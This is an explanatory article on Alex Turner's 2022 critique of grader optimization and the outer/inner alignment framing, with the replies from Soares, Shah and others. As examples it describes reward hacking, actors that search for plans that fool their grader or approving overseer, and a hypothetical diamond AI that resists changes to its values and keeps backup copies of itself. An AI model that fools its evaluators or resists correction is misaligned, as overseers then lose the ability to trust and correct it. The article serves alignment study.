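# Alex Turner's case against grader optimization and the inner/outer alignment split

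## What was the dispute about, and how did it begin?

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. In November and early December 2022, Alex Turner, an alignment researcher then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, published four essays against assumptions that many of his colleagues shared. He argued that designers should not build an AI whose goal is to earn high evaluations of its plans, and that an AI's values can be good enough even if they would not withstand every conceivable attempt to exploit them. In the last essay, he added that the usual division of alignment into an "outer" and an "inner" problem makes alignment harder. Rohin Shah, Steven Byrnes, Thane Ruthenis and writers close to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment nonprofit, disputed these claims. If Turner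 is right, researchers have put years into building evaluators that no AI can cheat when they could have avoided needing them.

### Rewards, graders and shards

A neural network computes its outputs from a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. To train one, developers choose a loss function, a formula that measures how bad each output is. An algorithm called gradient descent then works out, for every weight, which small change would lower the loss, and makes that change. In reinforcement learning the network takes actions and a reward function scores the results. Under the simplest "policy gradient" method, each update moves the weights by an amount proportional to

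R × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the network gives to action a in situation s, ∇ marks the direction of change in the weights that raises the logarithm of this probability fastest, and R is the reward. The reward only multiplies the update, so a positive reward makes the action more likely next time and a negative reward makes it less likely. Nothing in the formula requires the network to represent the reward or aim at it. Turner starts from this point in arguing that loss and reward shape a network's circuits without specifying its goal.

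Many proposals for advanced AI also involve an *actor*, which proposes plans or actions, and a *grader*, which scores plans. The grader can be a person, a learned model or a mathematical function. Turner doesn't object to using a grader only to produce the training signal, but he does object to what he calls *grader optimization*, in which the trained AI's main or only goal is to get high scores from the grader. If the grader estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce, such an AI pursues high estimates, and it produces diamonds only if that is the best way to get a high estimate.

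Turner's alternative draws on a theory of values that he developed with fellow alignment researcher Quintin Pope. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) illustrates it with a person who sees a friend smile. The sight activates the person's reward center, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led up to it, such as the decision to spend time with the friend or to tell a joke. This creates an influence on later decisions that is active in some contexts and not in others. Pope and Turner call such an influence a *shard*, and on their account a value is a shard. According to Turner's *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading* (2022), valuing doing well at school means having an influence on one's decisions that, across a range of situations, favors plans leading to learning, good grades and the respect of classmates.

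### The diamond maximizer puzzle

The standard example in the dispute, diamonds, comes from an older puzzle in *Diamond maximizer*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on alignment and mathematics. The puzzle is to describe a computer program that would create about as much diamond as an agent physically can. The solver may assume an impossibly large but finite computer, so efficiency does not matter.

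The goal is deliberately simple. Human values are complicated and contested, and a failure to build an AI that serves them might come from that complexity alone. Diamond is easier to define. Arbital counts a carbon atom as diamond when it has covalent bonds to exactly four other carbon atoms, and counts any nucleus with six protons as carbon. The program's score is the total time, in the relativistic sense, that all carbon atoms spend bonded this way, so it rises with both the amount of diamond and how long the diamond lasts. With a definition this exact, the designer should not have to worry that some strange object will meet it without being what the designer intended.

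The problem is still hard, partly because the computer is itself a physical object, and the program must understand this well enough not to destroy its own hardware. Any further programs it builds must also share its goal. The hardest part may be what Arbital calls *ontology identification*. The designer defines diamond in terms of carbon atoms, but the program has to learn how the universe works, and its eventual model of physics might contain nothing labeled "carbon atom". Someone must then specify how the goal connects to a model that nobody has seen yet. Arbital also describes an easier version, in which the computer stands outside the world it acts on and need not reason about itself, and suggests that ontology identification would still be unsolved there. The people who posed the puzzle concluded that even unlimited computing power would not let anyone aim an AI at a trivial target.

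### Outer and inner alignment

By 2022 many researchers would have divided the task of aiming an AI at diamonds into two. The vocabulary comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019). They call the learning algorithm the *base optimizer*, and the criterion by which it selects among networks, usually the loss or reward function, the *base objective*. Training may produce a network that itself searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well by some standard. Such a network is a *mesa-optimizer* ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta"), and its internal standard is the *mesa-objective*. Programmers write only the base objective; the mesa-objective is whatever standard the training process found that performed well in the training environment.

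The outer alignment problem is to close the gap between the base objective and what the programmers intend, and the inner alignment problem is to close the one between the base objective and the mesa-objective.

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind encountered an outer alignment failure in 2017. They trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, with rewards based on people's judgments of video clips, and the hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to be holding it. The fault was in the reward, which depended on how the grasp looked. Such failures are still standard course material. MIT's *Week 2*, a course page on outer alignment, lists "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" among the main types.

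To illustrate inner failure, Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. On the training mazes, this is indistinguishable from a reward of 1 for reaching anything red. If the developers then place the agent in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it may competently navigate to the red objects. The reward function was correct, but the agent learned something else. Hubinger and colleagues also offer, only as an evocative analogy, a comparison with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who sometimes decide not to have children.

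Evan Hubinger, the lead author, later restated both problems, and Turner (2022) quotes the old and new versions in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*. In the new version, a *training goal* is a description of how the model that the developers hope to get would work internally, and a *training rationale* is the argument for why training will produce that model. Outer alignment now means finding a loss or reward function such that a model that optimizes for it would be desirable. Inner alignment means constructing a training rationale that results in a model that optimizes for the function it was trained on.

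In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues accepted that developers might avoid the inner problem entirely by preventing mesa-optimizers from arising. The later definitions instead set the target as a model that optimizes for its own loss or reward function. Turner's fourth essay disputes that anyone should want such a model.

### Turner's plan for a diamond-making AI

Before that essay, a reader had remarked that Turner criticized outer and inner alignment more specifically than he considered alternatives. Turner responded in October 2022 with a concrete proposal, *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (Turner, 2022). In it, he tells a story in which ordinary training methods yield an AI that makes large numbers of diamonds. He warns that he invented much of the detail and that the story is not his best guess at how very capable AI will arrive.

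The story begins with a large network that has learned to predict images, text and other data, and so has a usable concept of a diamond. The developers train it to imitate people acting in simulations, including some who walk towards diamonds because they want them, and then put it in charge of a robot. They then use reinforcement learning, rewarding the network when it approaches a diamond and penalizing it when it approaches other things, such as a sapphire or a shiny white object that is not a diamond. The network has not yet learned anything about its own training, so it cannot behave well merely to keep training from changing some other motive. Turner expects the updates to strengthen the simplest rule that separates the rewarded cases from the penalized ones, roughly "if there is a diamond nearby, approach it".

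The tasks then get harder, from walking across a room to winning at chess and solving real mazes, with a diamond at the end of each. To stop the AI from settling for a few diamonds, the developers offer it gambles. In one, the AI gets a negative reward for choosing two certain diamonds and a positive reward for choosing a 50% chance of five. The gamble yields 2.5 diamonds on average, so the rewards encourage the AI to seek more diamonds. The AI also comes to value power, games, human approval and reward itself, but Turner expects the diamond shard to become the strongest because every rewarded task involves diamonds.

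What is supposed to keep it strong is the AI's own planning. Once the AI is clever enough to understand its training, it can predict how further updates would alter its values. If it mainly chooses plans by the diamonds they lead to, it will reject any plan that would make it care less about diamonds, because that plan leads to fewer of them. It might even keep earlier copies of itself to restore if its values drift. Eventually its competing shards settle into one stable set of goals, with diamonds foremost. (The AI also kills everyone. Turner accepts this in the story because the exercise tests only whether developers can aim an AI at a chosen target.)

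The developers don't need a scoring rule that holds up against every plan a brilliant AI could devise. They also don't have to define diamond, since the AI relies on the ordinary concept it has already learned and steers towards typical examples. But the plan depends heavily on getting the early rewards right. Turner allows for an occasional accidental reward, which would weakly reinforce some irrelevant habit. A consistent error is more worrying. If the developers regularly mistook good glass replicas for diamonds, they would reinforce an interest in things that look like diamonds to people, and the AI's later efforts to protect its values would protect that interest too.

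Turner acknowledges other gaps. He does not know how to ensure that the diamond shard forms or survives competition from the other shards. He also asks what happens when the AI's picture of itself changes. For example, an AI that thought it was a single robot might discover that it runs on computers across a server farm, and it is unclear what "being near diamonds" would then mean to it.

### Soares's reply

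Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, answered soon afterwards in *Contra shard theory, in the context of the diamond maximizer problem* (2022). He praised the proposal for being concrete but did not think it would work.

He doubted that the training would produce a highly intelligent AI. He argued that an AI trained only on diamonds would become a dim robot that steers towards diamonds. To make it think, the developers would have to add environments that reward thinking, and those rewards would foster internal goals that have little to do with diamonds, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Turner replied that his curriculum already included demanding tasks, but he agreed that values unrelated to diamonds would develop alongside the diamond value.

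Soares also expected the AI to develop various related interests in place of the diamond value, such as an interest in glitter, in stones cut a certain way, or in being close to diamonds. Turner asked why these should arise "rather than" an interest in diamonds, instead of alongside it. But he conceded that the diamond shard might fail to form properly and called this a primary way his story could go wrong.

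The deeper disagreement is about what happens when the AI reflects on its own values. Soares pointed out that human values often conflict, and that it is hard to predict how a person will resolve a conflict by thinking it through. Most people could not bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand others one by one, yet people can drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this might conclude that distant strangers deserve more concern, or that nearby people deserve less. The strength of a feeling doesn't predict the outcome either, because a person may greatly enjoy mocking a rival group, feel faintly uneasy about it, and on reflection side with the unease. Soares saw no argument in Turner's plan that an AI with many shards would settle on diamonds.

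Turner thought the argument was straightforward. If the AI decides mainly by asking which option leads to more diamonds, it will reject a new set of goals that would produce none. This is valid, but Turner states it on the condition that the diamond shard is still strong when the AI sorts out its values, and that condition is much of what Soares doubted. A commenter on Soares's post suggested that the shards most closely tied to planning, such as an interest in science or in power, might guide the reflection. The AI could then treat its pull towards diamonds as people treat a craving for ice cream, as a habit to work around. Another commenter answered that reflection is a situation like any other, so developers could reward the AI for concluding "more diamonds" while it reflects. That would help only if they can tell what the AI is really concluding.

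Finally, Soares objected that Turner had changed the question. The original puzzle was to build an AI that definitely optimizes for one simple thing, because anyone who could do that would have learned how to point an intelligent system at targets in general. Soares summarized Turner's approach as "train it around diamonds, do some reward-shaping, and hope". Turner accepted that he was aiming for something different, an AI that makes lots of diamonds. But he thought MIRI should never have chosen a pure diamond maximizer as a test problem, since a mind devoted to a single quantity is unnatural and extremely hard to produce. He added a note to this effect to his post on December 16, 2022. To the charge that he had no impressive new technique, he replied that he was "proposing that we don't need one".

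### The four essays

In the diamond post Turner had held back his arguments against rival approaches for later. They appeared over the following weeks as a continuation of *Shard Theory* (2022), a series by Pope, Turner and colleagues:

- November 2022: "Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs", written with Garrett Baker, argues that an AI aiming at high evaluations will look for plans that fool its grader, and that the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the highest-rated option to be overrated, makes this worse as the AI considers more plans.
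- November 2022: "Don't align agents to evaluations of plans" restates the case for readers who had missed the point, and distinguishes using evaluations to plan from having high evaluations as the goal.
- November 2022: "Alignment allows 'nonrobust' decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading" argues that imperfect values can be safe because they direct an AI's search for plans and are not the thing it tries to maximize.
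- December 2, 2022: "Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems" extends the argument to the outer/inner division as a whole.

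## Why would an AI that aims at high evaluations fool its evaluator?

In the first two essays, Turner criticizes a design that many alignment proposals share, in which an actor is meant to seek high ratings from a grader. For this design, the outer alignment problem is to build a good enough grader, and the inner alignment problem is to make the actor pursue high ratings. Turner objects that if developers solve the inner alignment problem and the actor is clever enough, its easiest way to get high ratings may be to find a plan that fools the grader.

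### What counts as grader optimization

A grader-optimizer looks for the plan p that maximizes Grader(p). Some readers took the term to cover any planning that involves a grader, so on December 26, 2022 Turner added a note to the first essay saying that the term applies only when high scores are the actor's main or only goal.

Turner does not count grading that only supplies a training signal as grader-optimization. He also excludes a person who thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun. This person uses a rating to choose, but he wants a good day. He would be a grader-optimizer if his only goal in life were to find and carry out the plan he would rate most fun.

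Turner's argument applies even when the AI cannot tamper with its evaluator. Alignment researchers already knew that an AI rewarded by a physical device might seize the device. In *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* (2022), Turner quotes a remedy described by the researcher Abram Demski, in which the AI judges possible futures by the device's present scoring rule. A future in which the AI has rewired the device then earns no extra credit, because the present rule gives none for rewiring. Turner's problem remains, because the grader need not be a physical device. It can be a mathematical function, or a plan's grade can be defined as how highly Albert Einstein would rate it if he thought about it for a while. A plan could contain something that would have misled Einstein, even though nobody can tamper with him now.

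### Evaluation-child and value-child

Turner and Garrett Baker explain the difference with a parable. A boy has been goofing off at school, and his mother can choose what he will care about. She can make him "evaluation-child", who cares about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well, or "value-child", who cares about working hard and behaving well.

Evaluation-child has a mental model of his mother, which he uses each day to evaluate plans. The model predicts each plan's consequences and adds a score for hard work to a score for good behavior, and he picks the plan with the highest total. Value-child discards any plan he expects to involve slacking off. At first both versions of the boy study, and the mother relaxes.

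Then the boy gets smarter. His mother has a crush on the gym teacher, which unconsciously raises her opinion of plans that put her son near the gym. Evaluation-child's model of her includes this quirk, so he works a little less and spends more time around the gym teacher. Later he studies her evaluation procedure in detail and discovers that if he chalks a strange series of symbols on a blackboard and tilts his head 63 degrees to the left, the model returns 10 million instead of its usual score of 8 or 9. He has no reason to ignore this, because his mother made him care about high scores. Value-child would have no use for the trick even if he learned of it.

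Turner denies that evaluation-child has almost the right goal. He compares a person fanatical about pink diamonds with one fanatical about white diamonds. He expects that both would make diamonds if they became superintelligent, but that a superintelligent AI devoted to evaluations of diamonds would make none, because nothing in its goal favors diamonds over any other way of getting a high evaluation.

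### The optimizer's curse

The gym teacher's influence is a case of the optimizer's curse. Ratings contain errors, and whoever picks the highest-rated option tends to pick one that was rated too high. Suppose that every plan is worth exactly 0, so that each rating is pure error, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A single rating averages 0, but the highest of three averages about 0.85, the highest of a thousand about 3.2, and the highest of a million about 4.9.

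On their own, these numbers are not alarming. The top rating grows only about as fast as √(2 ln n), where n is the number of plans. An AI that chooses among 10 actions at each of 100 steps has 10¹⁰⁰ possible plans, and if it could rate them all, the top rating would still average only about 21. Real plans also differ in value. If their true values vary as much as the errors do, then on average half of the top rating is genuine:

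| Plans compared | Average top rating if every plan is worth 0 | Average true value of the top-rated plan if values vary as much as errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 3.4 |

In this case a wider search is worthwhile because it gives the chooser a better plan, even though the plan falls short of its rating. Anyone who knew the size of the errors could correct for them by halving every rating.

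So Turner's conclusion depends on rare, enormous errors that a search can find, and random error alone is not enough. The blackboard trick earns 10 million points, so a correction that halves its score still leaves 5 million. Turner and Baker argue more generally that a statistical correction works only if its assumptions about values and errors are right, and that a search over a very wide space of plans will tend to find plans for which they are wrong.

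A search aimed at flaws also finds them much faster than a random search. Suppose the blackboard trick depends on 40 yes-or-no details. About one plan in a trillion (2⁴⁰) gets them all right, so an AI that rates a million random plans has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of finding the trick. But if each correct detail raises the score a little, the AI can test the details one by one and find the whole trick in about 40 trials. If it understands how the grader works, it may not need any trials.

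Capping the score would not help much. If the grader can give at most 1, some good plans may get a 1, but so will plans that fool it, and Turner suspects there would be many of these. He imagines evaluation-child writing a program that becomes a superintelligence, which then persuades the model of his mother to give the top score. Suppose this takes 10 fewer steps than persuading her himself, with 10 choices at each step. Then, among plans of a given length, 10 billion times as many begin with the program as with direct persuasion, because they can use the 10 spare steps in any way. An AI that picked at random among the top-rated plans would be far more likely to build the superintelligence than to persuade the grader directly. Another proposal, quantilization, is to pick at random from the best few percent of some ordinary set of plans. Turner asks which set and what percentage would yield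 mostly real diamonds, and doubts that an answer exists if the set is all plans.

### A system that works against itself

Simple goals don't seem to make the grader's job easier. Turner and Baker consider planting flowers, moving a single strawberry and even playing tic-tac-toe. In each case, they expect a superintelligent actor to exploit the grader if it searches real-world plans for one that gets a high rating. They infer that the difficulty comes from the design rather than the goal. Their diagnosis differs from the original conclusion about the diamond puzzle, which was that even a trivial target was out of reach.

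Turner also appeals to the non-adversarial principle, which tells designers not to build a computation that is trying to hurt them. Even if the computation fails, it wastes computing power. A sensible toaster does not contain a refrigerator that cools the toast while the heating element warms it. In grader optimization, the actor tries to trick the grader while the grader tries not to be tricked. When one reader suggested using many different graders and looking for plans they agree on, Turner replied that the actor would still be trying to trick each of them.

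Shah disagreed that a grader-optimizer works against itself. Turner had described a man named Bill who wants only to believe that he has acquired diamonds, and who studies neuroscience to delude himself better. Shah thought this goal was coherent. Bill might even pursue it carefully, for example by checking that electrodes in his brain would not turn him into someone else. He looks confused only to an onlooker who thinks he ought to want diamonds. This seems right, and it means that the conflict is between the AI and its designers. Turner replied that this was the conflict he had meant.

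Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against actors of comparable intelligence, and about 90% confident that this holds even if the grader is reasonably smarter. These are his judgments, and he offers no experiments to support them. He reasons that checking a plan is usually easier than inventing one, but that a grader loses this advantage when the actor knows how it works and designs the plan to defeat it.

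On this basis, *Don’t align agents to evaluations of plans* says researchers should give up several proposals. One is the approval-directed agent, which takes whichever action its overseer would rate most highly. The original proposal held that if the agent was smarter than the overseer expected, it would merely fail to use all of its intelligence, and developers could fix this by trial and error. Turner thinks the problem is mild if the agent has only a few actions to choose from, but if an action can be a three-paragraph text, he expects a smart agent to find texts that seriously mislead the overseer. He also rejects "approval-based amplification", in which the overseer has AI assistance, if the trained AI's ultimate goal is to get the assisted overseer's approval.

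Turner also criticizes indirect normativity, in which an AI pursues what idealized judges would endorse. He rules out asking what a simulated, much wiser humanity would say about each plan. He does not rule out an AI that works out which program such a humanity would recommend, runs it and then shuts itself down, although he thinks this has almost no chance of working in time. A commenter pointed out that the simulated judges could produce the same result by scoring the plan "run the recommended program, then shut down" 1 and every other plan 0. Turner agreed that this would work if the judges only had to compare two pieces of text. But he suspected that they would also have to check whether a plan described as running the program would really run it, and he tentatively kept his view.

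These verdicts concern the goal that the trained AI is supposed to have. They don't rule out using approval, or debates between AIs, as a source of training rewards. Turner told Shah that he expected such training to produce AIs with direct goals, and that "thankfully" nobody would get grader-optimizers. In practice, then, his warning applies only to researchers who want an AI to seek high evaluations, and to anyone whose training produces such an AI by accident.

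### How good does the grader have to be?

Some graders are impossible to fool. Someone wrote to Turner about a grader that gives a 1 for sitting on a chair and chewing bubble gum in one exact way, and a 0 for every other plan in the universe. An AI that maximizes this score will carry out that one plan. Evan Hubinger had raised a similar point months earlier, and Turner conceded it. His narrower claim is that nobody knows how to design an AI that picks the highest-scoring of all real-world plans and so finds a plan that its designers wanted but could not have specified themselves. This claim still covers most of the uses people would have for a very capable AI.

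Shah's objection goes further, because it concerns graders that have to judge unfamiliar plans. Such a grader can be wrong about some conceivable plans, as long as the particular AI it is grading cannot exploit its mistakes. He also thought Turner was imagining a grader with too little information. If an AI proposes to synthesize a certain DNA sequence and release it in a pond, a grader who sees only the finished plan may not know what the sequence is for. A better grader would see all the reasoning that led to the plan, and perhaps the AI's whole training history. It would also reject any plan that made the AI much more intelligent without improving the grader to match.

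Turner answered that the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, and that badly overrating just one of them will almost always ruin everything "in the limit". He also gave a reason to expect mistakes even from a careful grader. A simulated person has to score a plan to help at a soup kitchen without knowing what score another copy of that person gave a plan for political activism. The copies have no shared scale, so their scores will vary for arbitrary reasons, and an actor that can predict the scores will choose a plan that happens to get a high one.

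But at any given time, the grader faces an actor with limited intelligence, and under Shah's standard, it only has to stay ahead of that actor. Turner's argument shows that this gets harder as the actor improves, and that one failure may be enough. It does not show that the grader must fall behind, particularly if the grader can read the actor's reasoning. The two sides disagree about how hard it is to secure a grader, and neither had measured the difficulty.

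### Can any planner avoid the problem?

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about alignment, doubted that abandoning grader optimization would remove the danger. He argued that an AI that refuses to consider some plans still picks the remaining plan that looks best, and that plan may actually be bad. People already choose this way, and they still get scammed and join cults. He also worried that an AI that gave up searching for the best plan would be outcompeted by one that kept searching.

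Turner thought the worry about competition was backwards. An AI that considers every plan must spend effort protecting itself from the most misleading ones, so a sensible AI would not look for them. He said that he usually considers at most three plans, and that most of his planning happens in the habits of thought that suggest them. Most scams and cults also involve other people who design ideas to win converts.

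Dai replied that many crazy ideologies come from people who are honestly trying to answer hard questions. Turner accepted that dangerous thoughts might be more common than he had assumed, but not that this affected his original point. Dai then asked whether an AI as competent as a whole human society would have to search as much as that society does, and so meet dangerous ideas at least as often. An AI that wants to avoid being fooled is still safer than one that gains when its evaluator is fooled, so this does not justify grader optimization. But it suggests that considering few plans at a time is little protection. Shah similarly argued that if an AI chooses among only two or three plans, one has to ask how those plans were selected.

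One commenter suggested that the brain might select plans by starting with a sense of what plausible plans look like and shifting it towards plans that seem likely to achieve the goal. If the brain ignored plausibility and maximized only the apparent chance of success, it would produce nonsense that happened to score well. Another commenter replied that the sense of plausibility has to come from somewhere, and that relying on it is only a compromise because it makes an AI safer but less capable.

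One commenter argued that developers may have no choice but to have an AI use a learned estimate of reward to tell good plans from bad. An AI cannot learn a task by imitation if no human has done it before. If it also cannot practice the task enough to learn by trial and error, it has to plan using its own model of the world. The commenter was fairly optimistic, because Go programs search for high-scoring moves without trouble when the rules define winning exactly, and an AI that knew how uncertain its learned reward was could limit the damage from errors. Turner responded that he was not arguing against planning with a model of the world. That answers the objection that he wants AIs to stop planning, but a planner that searches widely for whatever scores highest on its learned reward is still exposed to the optimizer's curse, even if high ratings are not its goal.

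Byrnes separated two ideas that he thought Turner had run together. He suggested that the grader in people is roughly the feeling that something is a good idea. People choose the plans that give them this feeling, which he considered almost a tautology because it means that people do what they feel motivated to do. Hedonists and Bill, by contrast, want the feeling itself and do whatever will produce it. Turner did not disagree with any of this. He objected only to an AI that wants the high evaluation itself, and after further discussion with Byrnes he blamed the apparent dispute on his own unclear writing.

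Byrnes also thought that Turner's argument was really against simple graders that never improve, cannot notice that a plan seems sketchy, and face an enormous range of strange possibilities. He questioned whether an AI that values diamonds directly escapes the conflict with its programmer. In his view the conflict is still there, but "off-stage", because the AI's idea of a diamond may differ from the programmer's. When the AI acts on that difference, the programmer will see it as exploiting a loophole, even if the AI sees a clever way to make diamonds.

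## Is an AI that values the thing itself any safer?

Turner's alternative to a grader optimizer is a *values-executor*, an AI that makes decisions based on diamonds themselves rather than on anyone's evaluation of them. One objection is that this only moves the problem, because the AI's values may have to be almost perfect, just as a grader would. In *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*, Turner responds that a value can lose some of its parts and still work, that values direct an AI's search for plans rather than being what the search maximizes, and that an AI able to think about its own thinking will avoid plans that would deceive it.

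### Values with missing parts

Turner describes how a person might value candy through a "candy shard", a few thousand small rules that rewards have built up over a lifetime. One rule makes the person grab candy when they see it. Another makes getting candy a goal if hunger is above 50, sugar level is below 6 and candy seems obtainable. A third makes the person salivate on hearing the word "candy" when hunger is above 20. The person would still value candy without the salivation rule, and probably also if many of the rules disappeared, weakened or applied at slightly different hunger levels.

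Some changes matter more. If "flower" replaced "candy" in every rule, the person would eat flowers when hungry. It also matters how often an influence is active. Turner imagines a man who is kind except in one vacation home, where he becomes abusive towards his wife. If he knows this about himself and is not already there, he will stay away and try to get rid of the impulse. Charles Foster, who commented on a draft of the essay, pointed out that a good influence may also be active in one context but missing in another where the designers need it.

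One reader asked how anyone could know which changes are harmless, since a slightly stronger candy shard might suddenly make it attractive to kill everyone and take their candy. Turner agreed that abrupt shifts like this are a key source of danger, and said he wanted to learn which changes cause them. The candy example makes it plausible that values need not be exact, but a designer can't use it to work out how much error is safe.

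Shah worried more about wrong rules than missing ones. Developers might reward an AI for thinking "this will make pretty, transparent rocks" because the rocks happened to be diamonds. The AI could later fill the universe with clear quartz instead.

### Can an AI maximize its values?

Turner thinks it makes no literal sense to "maximize" a candy value, because a shard need not rank its outputs or produce a number. If someone searched for whatever most strongly excites the candy circuits in a person's brain, they would probably find something bizarre that has little to do with a future full of candy, even though the person really cares about candy. Turner concludes that nobody should expect to find a formula for human values in the brain that an AI could safely maximize.

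Turner objected to the warning that imperfect values would fail because of Goodhart's law, according to which a measure stops tracking its target once someone optimizes for the measure. In his view, an AI's values, which he calls shards, do the optimizing rather than being optimized. Shah thought this made wrong shards more dangerous, because they would direct a powerful search towards the wrong thing. Like Byrnes, Shah thought such an AI would seem to its designer to be searching for loopholes.

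Turner had answered a similar objection with the example of a child who likes mocha and whose parent likes latte. The child just wants mocha and is not searching for ways in which their tastes differ. But Turner accepted that a superintelligence that cared only about paperclips would kill everyone, and it would not need to search for differences either.

### How a diamond-valuing AI would plan

An AI that can reflect on itself can treat thinking as an action with consequences. For example, if it simulated hostile superintelligences in detail, they might persuade it that the simulation was an excellent way to make diamonds. But the AI can predict that this line of thought would lead to few diamonds and that improving its methods for synthesizing them would lead to more, so it works on synthesis. Turner illustrates this with a made-up score of −1 for thinking through the deceptive plan, although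 the AI would give the plan itself the highest possible score if it examined it.

This is also why Turner thinks Arbital's "easier" version of the diamond puzzle may be harder. The agent in that version does not reason about itself, so it lacks the defense he is relying on.

An appendix to the essay contains rough code for such an AI. It works as follows:

1. The AI starts with a plan to do nothing. Its model of the world predicts what would happen, and its diamond shard scores the prediction.
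2. The model suggests five changes to the plan.
3. For each change, the AI predicts the consequences of the changed plan. If the diamond shard scores them higher than those of the current plan, the AI adopts the change.
4. The AI carries out the plan, and returns to step 2 if it has not finished. The plan might be to look for nearby diamonds, or to run a different kind of search, such as research into diamond synthesis.

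(The printed code has a slip at step 3. It predicts the consequences of the old plan again, and so compares that plan with itself.)

Turner says the code leaves a lot out, but it does show that his AI would improve a plan step by step without ranking every possible plan. It also shows that the diamond shard responds to the diamonds in the predicted future, so being persuasive doesn't help a plan unless it corrupts the prediction. Turner accepts that this could happen by accident, but he does not expect the shard to favor a plan in which it fools itself.

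Vivek Hebbar, who had discussed these ideas with Turner in person, suggested another way to describe such an AI. It ultimately cares about an idealized utility function, U, which might capture what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better. It cannot compute U, so it relies on a rough internal evaluator, Eval. Suppose it uses Eval to rate the plan "search a huge number of plans and do the one that Eval rates highest". Eval can predict that this search would find plans that score high on Eval and low on U, so it gives the search a low rating. The AI might also replace Eval with another evaluator that it expects to match U more closely.

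Turner liked the framework but thought U was unnecessary, at least as an account of how people work. He thinks people have only shards, with no sophisticated utility function behind them. On this view, a diamond shard can reject the wide search simply because it predicts that the search would lead to few diamonds.

Without U, however, it is less clear what counts as an error in the AI's judgment. One commenter proposed comparing judgments made before and after the fact, as when someone is convinced he will like coffee, then drinks it and finds it disgusting. Shah gave a harder case, an AI that could make diamonds slightly more efficiently by allowing some impurities. It would have to decide how impure a diamond can be, and it would have a strong incentive to stretch the concept. Foster expected the AI to see the risk, and perhaps to accept 99.9% purity only after committing itself never to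 go lower. He guessed, with low confidence, that it would accept roughly the level of impurity it had first learned to accept.

### Two plans and two designs

Suppose that plan A makes 100 diamonds and gets a score of 100 from the grader, while plan B makes no diamonds but tricks the grader into giving it 10 million. The values-executor compares the plans by how many diamonds they lead to, so it picks A. The grader optimizer compares them by the score they will get, so it picks B. Both AIs understand that B works by tricking the grader, but only the grader optimizer benefits from that.

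Shah's objections suggest two changes to this example. In the first, the grader can read the reasoning behind each plan. It discovers the trick and gives B a 0, and the grader optimizer now picks A. In the second, the values-executor spent its training putting pictures of diamonds in front of its camera, and the developers rewarded it because they thought the diamonds were real. It now values pictures. If plan C prints a million pictures and makes no diamonds, this AI will pick C, although nobody has deceived it. Assuming that both graders give C a 0, the results are:

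| What the AI looks for | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamonds | 100 | 0 | 0 | A |
| High scores from the original grader | 100 | 10,000,000 | 0 | B |
| High scores from a grader that reads the reasoning | 100 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Pictures of diamonds | 0 | 0 | 1,000,000 | C |

Either design works if the developers get the crucial part (the values or the grader) right, and either can fail completely if they don't. Shah complained that Turner and his supporters were comparing a values-executor with the right values to a grader optimizer with a flawed grader.

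### What exactly is a grader optimizer?

Turner's code surprised Shah because it looked to him like a grader optimizer. One part suggests changes, another scores them, and the AI keeps whatever scores higher. If this was grader optimization, Turner had described a form of it that might work, and if not, Shah wanted to know what would have to change to make it grader optimization.

Turner replied that the grader's output had to be the AI's main goal. Shah still couldn't see the difference in the code, where the only point of suggesting changes seemed to be to get higher scores. He asked for a definition that covered the AIs that approval-directed designs, debate and similar methods might produce, but not Turner's code. It also had to imply a high chance of disaster for grader optimizers without implying an equally high chance for values-executors. Shah thought Turner needed such a definition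 to justify preferring his own approach to those methods.

Turner tried several definitions of a grader optimizer. In one, a grader optimizer bases its decisions mainly on some evaluator's outputs and tries to maximize those outputs. He admitted that none of the definitions was sufficient and that he remained "somewhat confused" about exactly what counts as a grader optimizer.

Turner first suggested that changing what the shard responds to would turn his AI into a grader optimizer. He later added that the changed AI would also think of different plans. An animal-welfare activist and a businessman have spent years caring about different things, so they think of different plans as well as scoring the same plans differently. An AI that was rewarded for raising a grader's output will have learned tricks for doing so, and might well think of studying how the grader works. An AI that was rewarded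 for getting diamonds will mostly think of ways to get diamonds. It could stumble on a plan that fools its own diamond shard, but its training didn't teach it to look for one.

Shah did not dispute this, but he asked why it should change the conclusion. If the difference comes from training, Turner needed to compare how developers would train each AI, but he had mostly compared the finished AIs. Shah asked why training would not produce "almost-value-child", who values doing challenging things that require hard work. This boy enrolls in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades.

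Turner guessed that he and Shah mainly disagreed about how hard it would be to give an AI the intended motivation. He considered this moderately hard to hard for a values-executor and "very very hard" for a grader optimizer, and he thought Shah considered both hard. Turner's most detailed account of how to do this for a values-executor was still his diamond proposal, which left unsolved the problem of forming the right shard.

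### Two problems or one?

Foster had meanwhile made a more systematic case to Shah. The developers of a grader optimizer must build a grader that the AI can't exploit and also make the AI pursue high scores from it. The developers of a values-executor only have to make the AI base its decisions on diamonds. Either AI needs a correct concept, of diamonds or of the grader, and Foster did not expect the concept of diamonds to be much harder to teach. Once an AI wants diamonds, its intelligence also helps the developers. It will check its plans, guard against people who try to fool it and improve its own judgment, because mistakes would leave it with fewer diamonds.

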